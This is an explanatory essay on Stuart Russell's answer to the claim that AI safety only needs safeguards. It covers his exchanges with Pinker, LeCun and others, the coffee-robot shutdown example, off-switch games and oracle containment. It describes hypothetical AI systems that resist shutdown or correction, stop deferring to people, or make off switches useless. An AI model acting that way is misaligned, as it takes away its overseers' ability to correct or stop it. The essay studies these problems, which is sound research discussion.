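# Stuart Russell's reply to "we'll just build in safeguards"

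## What is the safeguards objection, and how does Russell answer it?

The safeguards objection is an argument against treating advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a special danger. People who make it agree that a badly designed machine could do great harm, but say nobody would build one that way, because engineers will add safeguards to AI just as they put brakes on cars and guards on kitchen appliances. A safeguard here is anything intended to stop an AI system from causing serious harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers the objection in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers about keeping control of machines more capable than people. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make safeguards that would work for such machines, and that finding out is the job of AI safety research.

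The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gives the fullest version of the objection in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He argues that AI is "like any other technology" in that people develop it in small steps, design it to meet several conditions at once, test it before use and keep adjusting it. He attributes this routine to the "culture of safety in advanced societies". Around 1900, Western societies put up with shocking numbers of deaths in factories, homes and vehicles. Governments and engineers then learned from the accident statistics and changed regulations, devices and designs. By Pinker's figures, death rates from such accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks, and often by 99 percent. He complains that people who warn of an AI catastrophe write as though none of this had happened and engineers would suddenly give untested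 machines control of the physical world.

Pinker also argues that the disaster stories require a machine smart enough to rewire human brains but stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request. He thinks intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means, so engineers could hardly leave those abilities out.

Steven Pinker criticized Russell by name on this point in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Pinker accused Russell of a "two-step": imagining an outlandish technology with no obvious safeguards, then pointing out that we must have safeguards. "Well, yes; that's the point," Pinker answered, adding that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then ran AI research at Facebook, made the objection more bluntly in an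 online exchange with Russell, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives "without some safeguard terms in the objective".

### The standard model and King Midas

Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Its first edition, in 1995, closed with a section on what would happen if AI research succeeded. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it. He told Quanta Magazine that spring (*Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, 2015) that companies have "a huge economic incentive to get it right", since one or two household robots cooking the family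 cat would put buyers off. So he largely agrees with the skeptics that companies want to make AI safe, but he doubts that they know how.

Russell's answer starts from what he calls the standard model, introduced on page 10 of the 2019 Viking edition of *Human Compatible*, in which people build machines to optimise a fixed objective that people supply. Control engineers work this way when they design a system to minimise a cost function, and so do statisticians when they minimise prediction error. Such a machine succeeds when it achieves its objective, even if the objective is a bad one. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about this in 1960, after he saw a checkers program learn to beat its creator. He wrote that if we cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we gave it is the purpose we want.

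On page 137, Russell calls the difficulty the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and whose food and family then turned to gold too. A machine does what its makers asked for rather than what they wanted. Russell's modern example is a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible. It reads the medical literature within hours and proposes millions of untested compounds. Then it induces tumours in every living person, because mass trials are the quickest route to a cure. The harm comes not from a cruel aim but from an incomplete objective, because the best plan for reaching it sacrifices whatever the makers left out. The system lacks what researchers call *alignment*, a match between its aims and what people want. The wider task is keeping power over machines more powerful than we are, which Russell calls the problem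 of control.

Russell points out on pages 168 and 169 that a machine can weigh all its conflicting goals and still give no weight to a human concern that is missing from the list. It may understand perfectly well that people object, but nothing in the standard model makes the objection count. Pinker himself writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with his argument that a clever enough machine will do what we meant. Russell does find a clue in Pinker's intuition, though. Ignoring obvious human displeasure seems stupid to us because we care about other people's preferences and know that we don't know them all. Russell wants to build both traits into machines, and the later chapters of his book discuss how.

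### The passages in chapter 6

Russell replies to the skeptics in chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", where he briskly and sometimes scornfully reviews reasons for not worrying about AI. The chapter has no section devoted to safeguards, so his remarks on them are spread across his answers to several different complaints. He usually makes the point by comparing AI to nuclear power.

Some critics call people who talk about AI risk Luddites. In 2015 a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI. Russell notes on page 154 that the label would have to cover Alan Turing, Wiener and Bill Gates. He compares the charge to accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism for saying that a fission reaction needs control. In a magazine version of the chapter, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*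 (2019), he asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity".

A page later, Russell answers people who hear any mention of risk as a proposal to ban research. Someone who warns that containment could fail at a nuclear plant, he says, is asking physicists and engineers to put more effort into containment, not trying to outlaw nuclear physics. In both comparisons, safety work is part of doing the technical job properly. A skeptic could accept both and still expect AI containment to be routine, because neither shows that making AI safe is hard.

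Russell also answers those who say that warnings ignore AI's benefits, arguing that without safety the benefits disappear too (p. 157). He cites Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and reports that since 1990 the world has commissioned nuclear plants at about a tenth of the rate before Chernobyl. The figure also slightly supports Pinker, because an industry that loses most of its growth after a few accidents has every reason to avoid them. However, the nuclear industry already had those reasons when the accidents happened.

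On page 158, among the arguments for keeping quiet, Russell attributes to Pinker the view that calling attention to the risks of AI is inappropriate and counterproductive, because the safety culture of advanced societies will eliminate all the serious ones. Russell first notes that the same societies produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming. His main reply is that a culture of safety consists of people who point to possible failures and find ways to prevent them, so it makes no sense to cite the culture as a reason for them to stop. He compares Pinker's argument to seeing a hit-and-run accident and telling everyone not to call an ambulance because someone will call one.

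Russell's paraphrase of Pinker is harsher than the essay he cites for it. In that essay, Pinker does not ask anyone to keep quiet about AI, though he does say that panic over suitcase bombs and home-made bioweapons pushes governments into useless surveillance. In a passage from his earlier book *Enlightenment Now*, quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, he complains that writers on technological risk rarely consider the psychological effects of "the drumbeat of doom". That complaint is fairly close to "counterproductive", but "inappropriate" is Russell's interpretation.

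The ambulance comparison works well against anyone who treats the safety culture as a reason to stop looking for failures. It is much weaker against Pinker's historical claim that such cultures have mostly found the failures and fixed them. It also applies only if there has been an accident, and Pinker's whole case is that there hasn't been one. Russell thinks he can already identify the failure, writing that with AI "the standard model is the failure mode".

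In the last of these passages, on page 170, Russell says he would be happy to see the skeptics produce a simple, foolproof solution to the control problem. He doubts they will, just as he doubts anyone will find a foolproof way to secure computers or to generate nuclear energy with zero risk. This is a concession, because if zero risk is out of reach, the two sides must argue about how much risk is tolerable. Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer, suggested as much while moderating the LeCun exchange. He wrote that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance that we can fix the problem, while Russell might not be when the remaining chance is of an existential catastrophe.

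### The reply as an argument

People usually summarise all this in a single thought: working out the safeguards is exactly what safety researchers are trying to do. That summary is a reconstruction from the passages on fission, containment, safety culture and zero risk. The nearest Russell comes to it in one line is on page 163, where he discusses corporate assurances that AI will work in teams with people. A team fails if its members have conflicting objectives, so the assurance takes alignment for granted, and "highlighting the problem is not the same as solving it". In steps, the argument runs:

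1. Advanced AI will be safe only if its safeguards work.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make safeguards work for systems more capable than people.
3. Finding out how is what safety research does.
4. So anyone who calls the research unnecessary, on the ground that the safeguards will be there, is assuming the result of the work they dismiss.

Pinker accepts step 1 when he says "Well, yes". Step 3 is close to a definition, although a skeptic can fairly say that the people who build the systems will find this out as they go, without a separate field. The argument depends mostly on step 2. Russell supports it at the end of the chapter by saying that we don't know how to define human objectives "completely and correctly", which is a claim about one way of making a machine safe.

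Step 4 is also weaker than it looks. Pinker bases his prediction that the safeguards will work on a century of accident statistics, so he isn't begging the question. The charge holds only if being "more capable than people" (step 2) makes AI fundamentally different from the cars and factories that produced those statistics.

### Three kinds of safeguard

It also matters which kind of safeguard a speaker means. LeCun means an *objective term*, a part of the system's objective that developers write or train in, such as a penalty for harming people. The guard on Pinker's Cuisinart is an *outside safeguard*, which keeps fingers away from the blade without changing what the blade does. For an AI system, the equivalents are an off switch, isolation from the internet, or monitoring. Pinker's culture of safety consists of *institutional safeguards*: testing, standards, staged release, liability and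 regulation.

Step 2 could be true of one kind of safeguard and false of another, so Russell's reply has to be tested against each. The King Midas problem would do little damage if a sealed computer could reliably contain a system with a bad objective, or if regulators could catch every bad objective before release.

Russell is at his strongest on objective terms, the subject of his King Midas problem. He is more divided about outside safeguards than his reputation suggests. He rejects the off switch on page 161, because a superintelligent system would foresee its use and take steps to prevent it. But he has some hope for an "Oracle AI", a sealed system that only answers questions. At a 2018 workshop held by his Berkeley centre on what to do if superintelligence were certain within a decade, he proposed persuading developers to build an oracle first, since it would almost certainly be easier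 to control. He worries that no one has yet invented a firewall that is secure even against ordinary humans. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020), thought it was a better answer to say that if almost everybody uses AI for almost everything, keeping it in boxes is no more plausible than keeping electricity in a box.

Russell treats institutional safeguards least thoroughly, and he gives an example of them working. In the 1970s, biologists worried about splicing genes between organisms agreed on a moratorium and then on detailed safety guidelines, which the main American funder of medical research put into force. More than fifty countries later banned heritable changes to the human genome. Russell doubts that the example carries over to AI, because editing embryos is an easily identifiable procedure in a branch of medicine that regulators already watched closely,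 and general-purpose AI research has neither feature. This is a reason to doubt that bans would work, but it has little bearing on testing, staged release or liability, which are the safeguards Pinker has in mind.

Russell concludes on page 160 that the risks are "neither minimal nor insuperable" and that avoiding them will take a substantial amount of work. Alexander observed that this is a much weaker position than the one in philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, because Russell doesn't rely on a sudden leap in machine intelligence. His argument requires only that AI will at some point become smarter than people.

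Russell ends the chapter with a joke from Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). The skeptics think a couple of bright people should start on preliminary aspects of the problem, but that we shouldn't panic or try to ban AI research. The believers think the same things in reverse order. At the time, Alexander could say that both camps saw human-level AI as nowhere near and research bans as idiotic, according to an excerpt in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. Russell calls the summary brilliant, and it supports his case that the skeptics have already conceded the need for the work. But it also makes his own request sound smaller than it is. He wants more than work on "preliminary aspects". He demands that the field rebuild its foundations and give up the standard model, which he calls "simply bad engineering" in the magazine version.

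## Why can a safeguard not simply be added to the design?

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece in *Scientific American*, arguing that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. When LeCun shared it online, Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The plan that earns the most reward includes pressing the button. Russell pointed out that the robot needs no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power to do this, and called his point "a simple mathematical observation".

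Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 0.01 chance that the person switches it off first. Its expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person able to switch it off, and 1 if it prevents the shutdown without losing any reward. The difference is tiny, but a machine that maximises reward will prevent the shutdown because nothing else in its objective counts against doing so.

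LeCun didn't dispute the arithmetic, but he thought nobody competent would build that robot. He argued that once the coffee arrives, the robot has no further use for self-preservation and you can turn it off. Designers would put safeguard terms in the objective, along with a way to add more when unforeseen bad behaviour turned up. He also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. A second machine built only to stop the first would win every time, given similar computing power, because he held that specialised machines beat general ones. He compared worrying about a machine without safeguards to worrying about a car without brakes, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

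An off switch differs from a car's brakes because the coffee robot chooses its actions partly by their effect on the switch, while a car doesn't choose its route according to whether its brakes work.

### What a safeguard term has to cover

Suppose the designers follow LeCun's advice and subtract 0.05 from the reward whenever the robot presses the button. Pressing it now yields 0.95 and leaving it alone yields 0.99, so the robot doesn't press it. This small penalty fixes the example, but it covers only one action. Any other way of preventing shutdown is still better for the robot than doing nothing if it reduces the reward by less than 0.01. The designers can penalize more actions, but only those they think of, and the robot picks the best of all the actions available to it.

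The logician Moshe Vardi proposed a broader prohibition, telling the robot to fetch the coffee "while not disabling your off-switch". Russell replies on page 203 that a machine could leave the switch intact and still make it useless. He compares such rules to tax law, which people have failed for thousands of years to write without loopholes. He argues that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people generally won't be able to write prohibitions that stop it.

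A safeguard that penalised everything that makes shutdown less likely would also penalise behaviour nobody minds. A robot that walks faster gives people less time to switch it off, and one that truthfully says the coffee is on its way may persuade someone to leave it running. To rule out force and deception while allowing behaviour like this, the penalty would have to represent what people care about, which is the alignment problem the safeguard was supposed to avoid.

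LeCun's other proposals about the objective have related problems. He is right that the robot's incentive to resist shutdown disappears once it delivers the coffee, but the incentive lasts as long as the task, and curing cancer takes longer than fetching coffee. He also proposes a mechanism for adding terms to the objective later, as part of a wider case for correcting mistakes as they appear. This works only if the machine accepts the corrections. A robot that cares only about coffee can expect to deliver less of it after someone changes its objective, so it has the same reason to resist correction as to resist shutdown.

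### Is the coffee robot a fair example?

Zador objected that Russell had rigged the problem. He argued that attacking people is risky in the real world, because they retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, so it would almost never be the best plan. A machine powerful enough to ignore those risks, he said, could instead put an impenetrable shield around its off switch. Russell answered that Zador was changing the problem and then complaining that the answer had changed. He added that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

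Zador has a point about what the robot gives up by interfering. In the numbers above, it interferes only if it gives up less than 0.01 by doing so, and the example assumes it gives up nothing. Svarc makes a similar point about power in general in *Defending Alignment*. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but that doesn't mean he should always pursue more, because his other concerns limit how much he wants. This is a good reason not to treat conflict as inevitable, but it also makes safety depend on someone giving the machine the right other concerns in the right proportions.

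Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher at IBM, agreed that it would be easy to build a misaligned coffee machine but asked why anyone would. Russell said that people build misaligned systems all the time under the standard model, such as social media systems that maximise clicks. Rossi was more optimistic than Russell, but she also called alignment "still a research challenge", and his argument depends mostly on that point.

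LeCun objected that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had at least a hint of a design for an autonomous machine. Russell answered that nobody needs to know how a future system will pursue its objective to see that pursuing a wrong objective more effectively is a problem. LeCun replied that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. He said developers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without using that objective.

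This is a serious objection to the coffee calculation, which assumes a machine that works out the best plan for its reward. But it also weakens LeCun's proposal. If a trained system doesn't use its objective to choose actions, a safeguard term in that objective affects the system only through whatever habits training produced. Vincent Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), warns that imperfect training may produce a system that appears to pursue the correct objective but does so only in the kinds of situations its developers tested.

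The best case for LeCun's side comes from *Fetch The Coffee!*, an online post about the exchange. A machine that can handle any request in plain English must work out, without anyone programming in each answer, that "coffee" means a drink for the person asking, that it should come now, and that a photograph of a cup won't do. The same general understanding should let it recognize that a coffee run that kills someone is a failure, so it might be hard to build a generally intelligent machine without some safeguards emerging automatically. Commenters replied that such a machine's real objective would be something like satisfying requests, and that its designers could get that objective wrong even if every coffee run went well. Language models now take requests in this way, so researchers can test the argument.

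### The off-switch game

Several researchers have tried to write the general term that LeCun had in mind. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues looked for an addition to a machine's objective that would make it accept shutdown and change nothing else. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best Soares's group could get was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

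Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, instead describe a robot whose objective is to do what a particular person wants, though it is unsure what that is. The robot is considering one action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

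Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the person never makes mistakes, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, which yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even though its objective has no penalty term. A person reaching for the switch was an obstacle to the coffee robot, but this robot treats it as evidence that the action is bad.

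Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Russell gives an example on page 198 in which a robot considers booking a hotel that could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to its owner. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18.

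But people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. Some limit of this kind is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch.

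The limit of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, waiting beats acting by 10 × (1 − p − e). The robot should therefore defer only if the person makes mistakes less often than it would. A robot that is 99 percent sure gains nothing by consulting someone who errs 2 percent of the time. Once it is completely sure, it gains nothing by consulting even a perfect judge, and any chance of human error is a reason to act without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and also concludes that if people are less than fully rational, a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

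Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot permanently unsure. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance they have to strike, since a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of value grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, and a capable assistant has a great many.

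### What happens when the machine has learned enough?

The best-known criticism of this approach is called "fully updated deference", and is set out in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what people want only from the person at the switch. If it could also learn this by studying people, it could stay on, find out whether the action is worth +10 or −10, and then decide, which yields 6. That is as good as deferring to a person who never errs, and better than deferring to one who sometimes does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their conclusion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture", meaning that it depends on where else the machine can learn what people want.

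On pages 200 and 201, Russell asks whether a robot that keeps learning will eventually stop deferring to people, and answers "yes and yes". If the robot's initial beliefs allow for the person's true preferences, it converges on them, and no harm follows because it does what the person would have chosen. But the robot can also stop deferring when it is wrong, if its designers ruled those preferences out. In Russell's example, a robot starts out certain that its owner values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents. The true figure is 12 cents, so the robot becomes more and more sure that the answer is 25, and stops asking. Russell's remedy is never to rule anything out in advance, but he admits that he knows of no working robot that manages this.

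*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, relays a short debate on this point between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell argued that teaching a machine how to learn human values is real progress, even if it leaves work to do. Someone who can't find the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head, he said, has still achieved something by writing down an algorithm that finds it. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But if the rule is wrong, he said, the machine learns the wrong values and then has no more reason to accept shutdown than any other machine with a bad objective. Russell maintained that the machine would let people shut it off.

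Yudkowsky seems to be right about the case that matters most, where the machine has learned the wrong thing and people need to switch it off. By then, the machine may no longer be unsure. Uncertainty could still help, because a machine has reason to defer while it is still learning, and that might give developers time to catch a bad learning rule. According to Arbital, even this might not work for very capable machines, which would foresee what they were going to conclude and act on it early.

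The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but not which version the assistant's code is for. The assistant knows only which version the code is for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

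| Computer runs | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which can crash the computer, the average rises to 1.75, the most they can get. So even a person who reasons perfectly can be better off with an assistant that sometimes doesn't ask.

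Garber and colleagues show that two obvious fixes, giving the person more information or giving the assistant less, sometimes make the assistant defer less often. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Deferring less doesn't hurt the person in the model, because the assistant pursues exactly what the person wants. Outside the model, someone whose assistant has stopped deferring can't easily tell whether it knows better or has the wrong objective.

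### Can an outside safeguard work without alignment?

A safeguard placed around an AI system might work whatever the system aims at, just as a bank vault works whether or not the burglar shares the bank's values. Supporters of Russell's reply therefore go too far when they say, as they sometimes do, that any safeguard presupposes a solution to alignment. Svarc discusses a list of ways humanity might survive powerful AI in which alignment and oversight are separate entries. Oversight means reliably detecting and disabling systems with destructive goals, and it also covers LeCun's remarks about physical attack and a second machine.

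Russell expects a superintelligent machine to foresee that people might try to switch it off. He writes in the magazine version that we can no more "just switch it off" than beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". The comparison is persuasive for a machine that far outclasses people and has a reason to resist them. It has little force for weaker machines, and Russell himself says on page 172 that when machines were stupid and limited in scope, people had a good chance of switching them off, fixing the objective and trying again. The disagreement is partly about how long people will keep that chance.

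Conitzer points out that even if a machine doesn't resist, shutdown protects people only if they can judge when to use it and are willing to do so. They may be tempted to keep a dangerous system running because it is so useful.

LeCun's second machine, the guard, also has to be aligned, since somebody must make sure it has the right objective. Yoshua Bengio thought Russell was making this point when he called the idea of armed protector robots "terrifying". LeCun also suggested that AI systems could set the objectives of other, equally powerful ones. He compared this to a training method in which one neural network judges another's output, and Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased. Still, a guard with one narrow job may be easier to get right than a general-purpose assistant, and neither Bengio nor Russell showed otherwise.

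Russell concedes more to isolation than to any other safeguard. He points out that a sealed "Oracle AI" still has an objective, which is to give accurate answers in reasonable time (p. 162). It therefore has an incentive to seek more computing power and to influence what people ask. He thinks it might help to restrict the oracle to conclusions that follow provably from its information, because people could then check mathematically that it obeys the restriction. They would still have to control the process that decides which calculations to run. Russell still expects an oracle to be easier to control than a general-purpose agent, so he accepts that limiting what a system can do makes the problem smaller, even before anyone has solved alignment.

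After this concession, Russell can no longer say "presupposes", but he can keep his main argument, which requires only that nobody yet knows how to make the safeguards work. Developers would also have to give up superintelligent robots and assistants. Russell thinks they might accept this, because an oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars, and he would use the time to work on making it provably safe.

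## Does ordinary engineering practice suffice?

In the Future of Life Institute debate *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), Pinker reminded Russell of a remark Russell had once made in an interview, "No one talks about building bridges that don't fall down." Pinker argued that just as engineers consider a bridge that stays up simply a bridge, AI that avoids idiotic disasters is simply AI, without extra safeguards.

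A skeptic can accept that safeguards are hard to design and still see no reason for alarm. Keeping a bridge up is hard too, but bridge builders treat it as part of the job, because a collapsed bridge is useless to whoever paid for it. On this argument, an AI system that harms its users is likewise a bad product, so its makers will work out the safeguards through ordinary engineering practice. They will design a system, test it, watch how it fails and correct it, while customers and courts punish them for mistakes. If so, AI safety needs no separate field and no warnings about human extinction.

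Pinker had used the remark before, in a passage of *Enlightenment Now* adapted for Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. The article credits it to Russell without giving a source. Russell's slides for a January 2017 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, include a version under the question "Can we change the way AI defines itself?" He wrote that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" without adding that they stay up. He was describing what he wanted AI research to become, but Pinker quotes the line as though the field were already like that.

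Civil engineering wasn't always like that either. According to slides from USENIX, a computing association, a quarter of the iron truss railroad bridges of the 1800s failed. Engineers learned from the collapses and now use a safety margin of three to six times the calculated load. A skeptic can cite this history because bridges did become safe, though only after many had collapsed, and after each collapse engineers were free to build the next bridge differently.

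### Russell's answer to the bridge argument

Russell didn't dispute the value of a safety culture, but he repeated the point of his ambulance comparison, that somebody has to say how a design could fail. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he gave the example of a reactor cooled by molten sodium, where somebody has to ask what happens if the sodium touches the water on the turbine side. He said that expecting to solve the control problem without mentioning it was more like the culture of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

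Pinker replied that he supported looking for failure modes, but that a machine giving everyone tumours to cure cancer was too far-fetched to count as one. He conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers, but still thought the answer was to "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything.

Russell expected much less from testing. He said that Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault that produced wrong answers. (The fault, discovered in 1994, was actually in division.) He said that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification, would have caught it. Engineers can say exactly what the right answer to a division is, but to test a powerful AI system they would have to judge everything it might do to the world, and Russell doubted that anyone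 could write down what to check for. He said that lists of human values never mention the colour of the sky, yet plenty of people would be upset if a machine changed it.

But the Pentium case also supports Pinker's view, because the wider practice of finding and fixing faults worked even though the tests failed. Intel offered to replace the faulty chips and took a charge of $475 million, and Russell himself says that hardware designers now accept formal verification more readily, partly because of the error.

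Pinker also argued that the same complexity that makes it hard to foresee every failure makes it hard to build a superintelligence, which would have to cope with chaotic human reactions and learn about the physical world through slow experiments. This is a reason to doubt stories in which a machine's plans work flawlessly, and Russell agreed that some of those stories are physically impossible. But a machine can be powerful without being predictable. AlphaGo, for example, beat the best human players even though its designers couldn't foresee its moves.

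Russell also made a concession that the bridge argument didn't require. He said he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI will destroy us, because people would probably get early warnings and then either restrict further development or work out how to make it safe. That is close to Pinker's forecast, but they disagreed about what would make it come true. Russell thought it depended on people talking about the ways AI could fail.

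### Correcting mistakes after they happen

LeCun expects engineers to make mistakes and then fix them. He pointed out in his 2019 exchange with Russell that early jetliners lost wings, early cars had no seat belts and roads had no speed limits. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the most famous of those early jetliners, broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its fleet, made dozens of changes to cover whatever might have gone wrong, and resumed flights in March. About two weeks later, another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until it burst, which showed that metal fatigue was tearing open the cabin, not breaking off the wings.

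The history of the Comet airliner supports LeCun's argument, because engineers found a weakness they hadn't foreseen and learned to build safer aircraft. But their first repair didn't fix the cause. They found it only after a second disaster, and they needed a spare aircraft to test to destruction and the power to ground the rest of the fleet.

LeCun and Russell also disagreed about Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun wrote that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun called it "unremarkable", since bad side effects had appeared and the company had dealt with them. When Russell retold the exchange in the Future of Life Institute conversation, he said LeCun had admitted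 that Facebook dropped clicks because they were "the incorrect objective", but in the written exchange Russell supplies that reason himself.

Russell is right on the narrower point, since Facebook shows that clever people, and not only the "unbelievably stupid", give bad objectives to powerful systems. But Facebook could change the objective when it wanted to, because a system that selects posts doesn't model the possibility of being reprogrammed. LeCun described the remaining disagreement well. He thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective and that people must be able to update it, but disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has an objective nobody can modify.

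In May 2024 LeCun returned to the aircraft comparison in a post on X. He wrote that demanding urgent work on controlling AI smarter than people was like demanding in 1925 that someone work out how to control airliners carrying hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet was invented, and that doing so then took decades of careful refinement. He added that nobody yet had a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. That claim has held up poorly now that AI agents complete long software projects. His point about the order of discovery holds up better, because much safety knowledge depends on how a machine works.

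The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the skeptical case much further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the adoption of AI in real work. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations have to change how they operate and are slow to trust new tools where lives are at stake, and this leaves time to find failures. They also argue that a system would have to prove itself on less important tasks long before anyone gave it control over something important, and that a machine that took instructions literally enough to turn everything into paperclips would fail those earlier tasks.

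Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on outside and institutional safeguards, such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system can access. Their case is stronger than LeCun's because it doesn't require anyone to write a perfect objective. But people must still hold powerful systems back until there is good reason to trust them, and the approach assumes that good behaviour on small tasks predicts good behaviour on large ones.

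In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects appear. But they also urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Pinker is much more confident in the safety culture that advanced societies already have.

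### The nuclear comparison

Reactors are an exception to LeCun's rule that safety comes after invention, because physicists understood the most important safeguard before they built a reactor. A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium atoms and each split releases more neutrons. Its *reactivity* measures how far each generation of neutrons outnumbers the last. At a reactivity of 0.001, a thousand neutrons lead to about 1,001 in the next generation. If a generation lasts 0.0001 seconds, there are 10,000 generations in a second, so the power grows at a rate of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 per second. That multiplies it by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, every second, which is too fast for any mechanical control rod to keep up.

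What makes reactors controllable is that about 0.65 percent of the neutrons arrive late. They come from fragments of split atoms, which take seconds or longer to release them, at an average rate of about 0.08 per second. As long as the reactivity stays well below 0.0065, the chain reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so it has to wait for them. After a small initial jump, the growth rate is about

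0.08 × 0.001 ÷ (0.0065 − 0.001) ≈ 0.015 per second,

or 1.5 percent a second. The power takes about 48 seconds to double, which leaves plenty of time to move the control rods. But at a reactivity of 0.0075, the neutrons that arrive promptly are enough to produce an excess of 0.001 by themselves, and the power again multiplies by about 22,000 every second.

Physicists in Washington discovered delayed neutrons in 1939, and Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942. Fermi therefore knew in advance roughly how fast the reaction would grow and how far he could push it. Nobody has a comparable theory of trained AI systems that would let developers predict where the safe range ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress this contrast in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They use Chernobyl to show that even people who understand the physics are in danger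 when they run a process that amplifies itself, moves faster than they can react and leaves little margin for error. They argue that AI developers face similar dangers without that understanding.

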